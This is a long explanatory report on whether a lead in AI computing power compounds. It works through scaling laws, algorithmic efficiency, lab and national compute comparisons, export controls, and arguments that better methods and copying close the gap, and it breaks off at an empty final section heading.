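# Compute, infrastructure control and the pace of AI progress: does a lead in computing power compound?

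## The question, and the terms it needs

Compute means computing power, the arithmetic that specialized chips carry out to train and run AI models. Since 2020, the companies behind the most capable language models (programs that learn to predict text and can then converse, write code or prove theorems) have increased the compute in their training runs about fivefold every year. Many people in AI see that growth as the main reason the models have improved. They argue that progress comes from scaling, which means training larger models on more data, and that scaling takes compute. On this view, whoever controls the chips, data centers and power supply gets better models, spends the revenue from them on more chips, and pulls further ahead.

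OpenAI made a version of this argument to its investors in April 2026, in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to taekim's newsletter post *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI wrote that "scale is now a real differentiator" and that its build-out was "materially ahead and widening" compared with Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, so it had a motive to stress its lead. Part of its case had little to do with smarter models. OpenAI wrote that compute had become "a product constraint", meaning that a lab short of chips cannot serve the customers it already has.

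The general argument combines three questions. Does compute set the pace of the whole field, so that progress everywhere would have been slower with half as many chips? Does a larger share of the world's compute put a lab or country ahead of its rivals? Does such a lead widen by itself? Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the other two. If every lab tripled its compute next year, the field might advance rapidly without any lab changing rank. A lab might also lead for years because it always has twice its rival's compute, without that lead compounding. A lead compounds only if it makes the leader's compute grow faster than its rivals', so that the ratio between them rises.

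A gap in computing power can grow in absolute terms while the ratio stays the same, so "widening" is ambiguous. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, a ratio of just under 1.4. If both tripled, the gap would grow from 0.5 to 1.5 gigawatts and the ratio would not change. OpenAI's forecasts implied a rising ratio. It expected Anthropic to reach 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and itself to reach a "low double-digit" figure, which the research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), took for illustration as 12. That would make the ratio 1.5 or more. Spending growth suggests a falling ratio instead. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a proxy for chips, but if those rates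 lasted, the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's would fall by a quarter every year.

### Counting compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the size of a job, such as a training run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run well below their peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, achieves only 15 to 35% of peak speed on a closely related chip. xAI's Grok 4 was the largest known training run when Epoch AI summarized its findings, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a quarter of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would need nearly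 four months for that run.

No large lab runs on a single type of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. The unit overstates the performance of some chips and understates that of others, because peak speed doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

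Companies more often disclose gigawatts, the electrical power their data centers can draw. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Each gigawatt supports more computing power as chips improve. By the same estimates, OpenAI had roughly half a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and roughly 900,000 two years later. Over that period, its electrical capacity grew about ninefold and its computing power about seventeenfold.

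None of these figures show who owns the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. In this report, infrastructure control means owning the chips, data centers and power that AI runs on, or having firm contracts for them.

Labs use compute for three purposes. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experiment compute goes into the work before that run, which includes trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models for their users. The final run is the best-known use, but it takes a small share of the spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference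 in 2024, based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu put the final training runs at just under 10% of that $5 billion. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts to list in Hong Kong, with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

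The fivefold annual growth refers to training compute alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown around 10,000-fold since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of four to six for the annual growth factor. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year; multiplied together, the two give a little over five. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because labs have published little about their closed models since early 2025. Individual models also depart from the trend. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, in a year when the company's spending on research and development compute was set to rise from about $5 billion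 to about $9 billion. The compute used in a final training run can therefore fall even while a company's total research and development compute is growing.

### The scaling law

The belief that compute matters most predates the current AI boom. In the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that computation keeps getting exponentially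 cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually win. Because cheaper computation reaches everybody, his argument concerns the pace of the field and has almost no bearing on who leads it.

A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, quantified the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and measured their loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew, over eight orders of magnitude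 in compute. The design of the network mattered little by comparison. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

The usual form of the law today, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−a)

where C is compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor cannot know what a person will write next. What lies above the floor is the reducible loss, and it shrinks in proportion to C^(−a). Take a = 0.1. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. To halve it, a lab needs 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10 times the compute, about 1,000 times as much. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

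| Exponent a | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.19 | 35% | about 40 times |

The rows span published fits. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.05 for language, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found 0.1 to 0.19 for small images, depending on their resolution. The language figure comes from a fit to the total loss, because Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate the floor for text. Such a fit understates the exponent for the reducible part of the loss. Where half of the loss is reducible, a true exponent of 0.1 looks like 0.05. So 0.1 is a reasonable value for illustration, but it is not a measurement of current models. The law is a curve that fits the data over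 a certain range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can change between regimes.

With the same exponent, fivefold growth in compute cuts reducible loss by about 15% a year and halves it in a little over four years. A lab with 1.4 times its competitor's compute, about OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025, would have a reducible loss about 3% lower if both put all their compute into one run with the same methods. If both labs' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio between their reducible losses stays constant, so the formula alone doesn't make the lead compound. A widening gap would need another cause, such as revenue or AI systems that speed up research.

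A 3% change in loss may still matter, because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. On the company's own test data, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for the far more capable GPT-4. Similarly, when Henighan and colleagues had earlier adapted image-generating models to recognize objects, recognition kept improving with model size even after the original loss had nearly reached its floor.

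Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues used the law to advise putting most of any increase in compute into model size, so that ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times the data. Developers largely did this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

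Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. All three estimates had the two growing in roughly equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and took less compute to run. Only these two runs were comparable at large scale, which is limited evidence for a general rule, though the many smaller runs were consistent with it.

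The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured losses. They gave every model the same training length and the same schedule for slowing its learning down, then read off losses partway through. A model stopped in the middle of a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule fits a short run, so this method distorted the estimated value of additional data. Many of their models were also very small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the later ratio of 20 to 1 minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use now deliberately go far past that ratio, because a small model with a great deal of training takes less compute to run.

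### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, so FLOP alone cannot explain what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures the rest, is the factor by which better methods or data cut the compute a lab needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by that factor.

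If last year's methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's need 2.5 × 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of four. A lab that still uses 10^25 FLOP now has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount it would have needed to build an equally good model with the old methods. A rival with three times the chips but last year's methods has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lab with a third of the hardware is ahead. How long it stays ahead depends on how quickly the rival learns the new methods, which depends more on secrecy, publication and copying than on chips.

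The real-world size of the factor is very uncertain. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of ten times a year, with a plausible range from two to fifty. The definition also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be false. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the compute used. Hoffmann's correction is an example, because the old recipe strayed further from the best split as budgets grew, so the labs with the largest budgets had the most to gain from dropping it. With improvements like that, a lab with few chips gains less from the same idea than a lab with many.

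## The case that compute decides and that a lead in it compounds

People who think compute decides the race usually accept that better methods matter, but they argue that methods spread and chips don't. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, has the plainest version of this argument. It argues that a large model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it. It also argues that one country's advances in method soon reach the other through ordinary diffusion or theft, so they hardly affect the ranking and the difference in hardware remains. The post puts the American hardware advantage at ten to one and converts it into a lead of one to two years.

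How many months a compute lead is worth depends on how fast the field's compute is growing. If everyone's training compute grows fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about 17 months, and a lab with a third of it in about eight. The leader's compute grows by the same factor in that time, so a constant ratio of compute gives a constant lead in months. This calculation is rough, and it gives 21 months for a 16-fold advantage in compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such an advantage should be worth about 13 months. The institute also estimates that Chinese labs recover half of those 13 months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

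The argument so far doesn't explain why a lead would grow. That requires feedback, and OpenAI has described the feedback it expects. On March 31, 2026, announcing $122 billion of new funding, OpenAI (2026) called durable access to compute "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system". In the memo to investors about a week later, as taekim reports, OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and gave a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, of which it had already identified more than 8. It also presented its infrastructure spending as self-reinforcing. In the summary by Quartz (2026), better models and hardware lower costs, and the savings pay for better products, which attract more customers and revenue.

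Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a few months earlier that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. OpenAI replied in the memo that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". The two companies disagree about how fast a lab should buy chips, but they are closer on competition between countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible". In an essay on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic compared a future in which America has defended its compute advantage with one in which it has left loopholes open and Chinese firms have caught up.

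RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a different argument for a national lead, based on total compute, which limits how many AI "virtual employees" an economy can put to work. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but thought this mattered less than people feared. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one flagship model, but it can't run that model at scale or try out many others. The forecast was too generous, since ChinaTalk still put Chinese models six to seven months behind in late 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on it. RAND put the American advantage in total compute at roughly ten to one, though its own chart, with 77% for the United States and 12% for China, gives a little over six to one.

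Eighteen months later, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) based a policy argument on a nine-to-one ratio. The paper, from the research group Forethought, concerns "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier research below its top speed for safety while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack thinks the United States is far enough ahead to do this. Its lead in research is only a few months, and copying or espionage could erase much of it overnight, but its lead in compute is several years. Parrack also expects the compute lead to matter more as AI improves, because chips will increasingly speed up research and supply labor.

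### A test for compounding

Whether any of this compounds depends on how a lab's existing compute affects its growth. A small formula, an illustration made for this text, helps to separate the cases. Let K be a lab's compute, and suppose that it grows as

dK/dt = s · K^g

Here s covers the factors in a lab's growth that don't depend on its size, such as good products or patient investors. The exponent g measures how strongly compute helps a lab get more compute. Dividing both sides by K gives the lab's growth rate, s · K^(g−1). If two labs have the same s, the larger one grows faster only when g is above 1. When g is 1, they grow at the same rate and the ratio of their compute stays constant. When g is below 1, the smaller lab grows faster.

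Take a leader with 3 units of compute and a rival with 1, and set s to 1:

| g | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Ratio after one period (from 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.1 |

A growth rate of 1 multiplies the stock by about 2.7 in one period, so at the rate the big labs now raise their spending, a period is a little less than a year. Even in the top row, the leader's margin in chips grows from 2 units to 3.8 while the ratio falls. In the bottom row, the leader's stock would become infinite after about four periods. That is physically impossible, so a g above 1 can describe growth only until money, chips or power run short.

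The rival in the bottom row could keep pace if its s were 25% higher. A modest advantage in products or management can offset a threefold lead in chips, even when that lead would otherwise compound. Gains that reach both sides equally don't change the ratio, as Epoch AI observes about efficiency tricks.

### Money: models earn revenue that buys chips

OpenAI's announcement describes the money loop in four steps. More compute gives more intelligent models, better models give better products, better products bring adoption, revenue and cash, and the company reinvests the cash. Every step can be true without the lead growing. If a lab with three times the chips earns three times the revenue and reinvests the same share of it at the same prices, g is 1.

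The loop therefore works only if revenue per chip rises with the number of chips a lab has. It might, because a training run costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model, so a lab with more capacity to serve customers can spread that cost further. RAND makes the same point with its factory example, in which the owner of ten factories has lower unit costs than the owner of one. OpenAI also expects better products and deeper use by businesses to increase "revenue per unit of compute".

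But revenue per chip can rise over time at every lab because all the models are improving, so a better test is to compare a large lab with a smaller one in the same month. In April 2026, the smaller lab had more revenue. OpenAI had just reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, while Anthropic had passed an annual rate of $30 billion with about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, by OpenAI's own estimate. By August, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the gap had grown. One pair of companies can't establish the value of g, because Anthropic may have had the higher s, but this pair doesn't support a value above 1.

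This loop currently depends on investors because profits don't cover the spending. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on data centers and chips by 2030 and doesn't expect to make a profit for years. Investors must keep believing that compute will turn into revenue, and the memo was an attempt to persuade them. Amodei's complaint that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" is about this step. A lab that commits to chips years ahead must pay for them even if demand arrives late, and in that case a smaller lab with fewer commitments survives more easily.

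A company's success may also come before its lead in compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic as a familiar pattern in technology, in which a strong founding team, a well-placed product and some luck bring early success, which then attracts investment, customers and talented staff. Compute is one of the things the money buys. On that reading, a lead can reinforce itself for years, but giving a weaker company the same chips wouldn't put it ahead. Its examples are Meta, xAI and Google, which could all afford frontier models but had been less successful with them as of spring 2026.

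### Research: more chips allow more experiments

A lab finds better methods mostly by trying them, and each trial takes chips. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once and test them closer to the size of the final run, where improvements that depend on scale become visible. Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held more widely, a lab would need four times the chips to work twice as fast.

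Even so, this loop can compound while the ratio of chips between the labs stays constant. If the slower lab's algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a lab working 1.9 times as fast would improve its own about eightfold. After one year, the faster lab's lead in effective compute would have grown by a factor of 2.7, and after two years by a factor of more than seven. The lead would compound because more compute makes algorithmic efficiency grow faster.

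For that to happen, the methods must stay inside the lab that found them. But the case for compute starts from the premise that methods spread quickly, which is why hardware is supposed to decide the ranking. If methods do spread, the leader's faster research mostly raises the level of the whole field, and the leader keeps at best a head start of some months. If they stay secret, the research loop works, but a smaller lab can also keep what it discovers, so hardware decides less. A defender could consistently argue that methods leak slowly enough for a lead to build up and fast enough to stop a lab with less compute from getting ahead through better ideas. This argument needs a particular speed of leakage, and neither Parrack's estimate nor the blog post gives one. ChinaTalk argues more modestly that labs with more chips run more experiments and find more, and that Chinese innovations reach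 American labs as well. This gives the compute-rich side an advantage, but ChinaTalk doesn't claim that the advantage must widen.

The loop also needs ideas to remain about as easy to find. If every improvement makes the next one harder, the leader reaches the harder problems sooner. Its lead in methods then stops growing once it reaches a ratio that depends on its lead in chips.

### AI labor: more chips run more AI researchers

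Until recently a lab needed chips to run experiments and people to design them, and a smaller lab could hope to compete by hiring better people. The AI labor loop begins when AI systems can do much of the researchers' work, so that chips supply both the labor and the computing power for experiments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the number of researchers speeds research up by 30%, and that doubling the compute for experiments does the same. A lab with twice its rival's chips and an equal staff works 30% faster. Once the researchers are AI systems that also run on chips, twice the chips can provide twice the researchers as well as twice the experiments, and the lab works 69% faster. People who accept the loop therefore expect the exponent on compute to rise, so they are unimpressed by evidence that leads have failed to compound so far.

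Second Thoughts describes the usual forecast that whoever has the best AI will use it to speed up their own research and leave competitors further and further behind. It attributes little of the lead OpenAI and Anthropic had built by early 2026 to this effect, because AI tools had until recently been too weak to change the overall pace of research. But it argues that AI began to speed up its own development in 2026.

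In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, roughly estimate how far compute limits this process. They propose that AI companies move compute away from research on making models more capable. They estimate that capping this research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a stage at which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by a year. Their example company devotes 64% of its compute to this research, so the cap would cut that share more than fourfold. Under a square-root rule like the one implied by Parrack's figures, research would run at about half speed, and a year's progress would take two. Because the cap would apply to every lab, the estimate concerns the pace of the whole field and gives little evidence about whether one lab would pull ahead of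 the rest.

One lab can pull away from its competitors only if three conditions hold. First, additional AI researchers must add useful work, which is doubtful where the bottleneck is waiting for experiments. Second, the lab must have enough chips for both the AI researchers and the experiments, since they run on the same hardware. Third, competitors must not be able to use the same AI. This last condition conflicts with the money loop, in which a lab earns its revenue by selling its best models to everyone. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. Anthropic was in effect speeding up a competitor's research. The leader then has a private advantage only while it uses a model it has not yet released, a period that ChinaTalk says is often months at OpenAI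 and Anthropic.

For countries, the argument about AI labor is mainly about deployment. RAND holds that an economy with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many AI workers in areas such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research itself, and that the advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". But ten times the workers is a constant ratio. It would compound only if the United States turned the additional output into new chips and power plants at a faster rate than China did, and RAND gives no figure for this. It is not obvious that the United States would be faster, since China already outdoes it in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure, according to the Astral Codex Ten post.

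Parrack argues more cautiously that if American and Chinese AI stayed roughly equal in quality, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much of it, enough to put several AI defenders against each AI attacker. The ratio could reach 17 if China used half of its compute for research and the United States used only the same amount. Counting American compute as 9 units and Chinese compute as 1, that would leave 8.5 units for American deployment and 0.5 for Chinese. If four American labs each matched China's research compute separately, rather than the country matching it once, 7 units would remain, or 14 times China's.

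### Supply: early contracts take scarce capacity

The remaining loop works by holding rivals back. In a commentary for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum describes the AI race as one of "cornering a physical resource". Chip factories, advanced packaging (which joins processors to their memory), high-bandwidth memory, power stations and grid connections all limit how fast supply can grow to meet demand. While supply is tight, a lab that contracts for capacity early leaves less for everyone else. In the formula, the leader's purchases lower its rival's s.

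Anthropic's difficulties in early 2026 look like an example, but its own cautious buying and a surge in demand are enough to explain the strain on its capacity. Second Thoughts describes frequent service outages and at least three occasions on which Anthropic accidentally made its coding tool worse while trying to free up capacity. OpenAI pointed its investors to the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of compute had led Anthropic to restrict a new model, Mythos, to selected partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* gives safety as the reason and treats the shortage as speculation. None of these accounts traces the strain to capacity that OpenAI had reserved.

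A scarce supply helps a lead compound only if the leader gets a larger share of the new capacity than it has of the old. Suppose a leader with 3 units and a rival with 1 compete for 4 new ones. A split of 3 to 1 leaves the ratio between them at 3, a split of 3.5 to 0.5 raises it to 4.3, and an even split cuts it to 1.7. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be splitting new capacity in nearly the same ratio as their existing capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that their commitments to buy compute stood at $750 billion and $517 billion in September 2026. That is a ratio of 1.45, compared with a little under 1.4 for their capacity at the end of 2025. Dollars committed over different periods and at different prices are a poor measure of chips, so the small difference means little.

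The sellers have reasons to keep more than one customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply both labs, and in the same week as the memo Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Owners can also resell capacity they don't use, as xAI did when it handed its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Shortages also encourage companies to develop new sources. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was considering making its own chips, which would cost around half a billion dollars to design, because it could not get enough from other companies. Large builders don't always get what they plan, either. OpenAI paused a data center project in Britain that same week, citing energy costs and regulation. The loop holds only if all these ways around a shortage are slower than the leader's next round of contracts.

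A government can use the law to block a rival country's access to computing power, while a lab can only try to limit its competitors' access through contracts. American export controls keep advanced chips and some of the machines that make them away from China, and most of the argument that a country's lead compounds depends on these controls.

### What Parrack's opponents would say

Parrack considers three ways the national advantage could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies go on competing with each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the strongest version of this argument, that national totals don't matter so long as China can gather enough chips for at least one lab to match the Americans. When the leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China had enough to match them and might keep up as clusters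 grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

Parrack says that if China put half of its compute into research, each leading American lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. That looks optimistic on figures for the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold. If the United States held three quarters of the world's stock and nine times as much as China, half of China's share would be about 4% of the total, roughly half of what OpenAI had. OpenAI could have matched a pooled Chinese program, but only by giving up much of its other work.

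The CSIS argument has weakened as the largest sites have grown. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimated that China had about a million H100-equivalents in Chinese-designed chips and rented almost another million in data centers abroad. With these and whatever American chips China has imported or smuggled, a pooled program could probably still match one such site, but only by committing a large part of the national stock. CSIS itself expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if scaling continued.

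Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. They have failed before. RAND reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy, giving China the equivalent of roughly a million H100s. The current weak point is that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what it can use for frontier models, is in foreign data centers. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It is uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule.

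Over a longer period, chipmaking machines matter more than the chips themselves. In 2024 and 2025, China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography systems a year, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips. According to *The Lithography Lever*, at that rate China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. The American lead may last, but if Washington has to renew it every few years by closing loopholes, it isn't growing by itself. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, too, the American advantage survives or shrinks depending on what policymakers do.

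The third possibility is that the United States slows down, misjudges its margin and lets China pull ahead. Parrack's main argument partly addresses this risk. Because research speed depends on compute, the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China, continue to extend its lead and use the rest of its chips for safety, security and deployment. If the research advantage never appeared and the two sides stayed level, the United States would still have nine times as many AI workers. That advantage would be less reassuring if China had the better model, because nine copies of a weaker system may be unable to do what one stronger system can.

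ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up compute loses less ground than it seems to, and a misjudgment does less harm. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, every halving of American research compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. By the same conversion, a lab that doubles its chips while its rivals add none gains about three months.

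## The case that better methods and copying close the gap

People who doubt that compute leads last point out that methods improve quickly, so a lab needs less compute each year to build a model as good as the leader's present one. Converting a lead in chips into months leaves this out. Methods also spread, because researchers publish papers and change employers, and because anyone who pays to use a model can train another model on its answers. On this view, the leader funds the exploration and its rivals get much of the result for a fraction of the money.

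### How long a tenfold gap takes to close

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no new chips, can match the leader's present best model once its algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Efficiency is 3 times higher after one year and 9 times higher after two, so the lab gets there in about 25 months. If its compute grows as well, the time in years is

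t = ln R / ln(a × c)

where R is the leader's compute divided by the lab's, a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and c is the yearly growth in the lab's own compute. For a tenfold gap, the formula gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lab's compute stays constant | Lab's compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
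| 10 times | 12 months | 7 months |

With fivefold growth in compute and no better methods, the same lab would need 17 months. The times in the table are for a lab that learns every new method immediately. If a lab in the middle row learned them six months late, it would arrive six months later with constant compute and about two and a half months later with growing compute.

### Convergence through diminishing returns

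Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take the argument further. They claim that even a developer with a small, fixed budget will end up close to the best models in the world, because extra compute buys less and less. They use a scaling law with an exponent of 0.155 and a floor of 1.7:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The small developer spends $1,000 on every later run, while the leader raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4 times the computation per dollar each year) and better methods (2.8 times the efficiency). The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The formula gives these results:

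| Years | Leader's compute relative to the small developer's | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing, because both models approach the same minimum loss and the leader has almost no reducible loss left. With the much lower exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

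In the model, the gap closes only when measured as the absolute difference in loss. The small developer's reducible loss is 1.2 times the leader's after one year and about 7 times after ten, so by that measure it falls steadily further behind. Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons for caring about the absolute difference. Scores on a typical benchmark flatten out as loss falls, so a small difference in loss eventually makes little difference to the score. And the smaller the difference, the more text an ideal observer must read to tell which developer's model predicts better. They also accept that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. In direct competition, such as a game or a footrace, a tiny advantage can be enough to win every time.

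Their small developer is a hobbyist, but suppose it were a rival lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate. The rival's reducible loss would be 1.43 times the leader's as long as the scaling law held. Both losses, and the difference between them, would shrink by about a third each year. The rival would never catch up, though users might find the difference harder and harder to notice.

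The model's central assumption is that both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain what happens when models learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or from AI-generated data. Both are now standard parts of training, and both can change what a model learns as well as how well it learns it. The evidence the researchers found in 2025 was also thin. When they held the cost of running a model constant, by comparing models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on a hard exam-style benchmark. When they held model size constant, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was steady or growing.

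The two results fit together because the cost of running a model of a given quality falls much faster than the cost of training one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running it falls ninefold each year, the slowest estimate they considered. A user with a fixed budget can therefore soon afford to run a model ten times as large, which takes 100 times the compute to train under Chinchilla's rule. So their case is stronger for customers, who can buy nearly the best AI a little later, than for labs that have to build it.

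### Better data as the hidden part of progress

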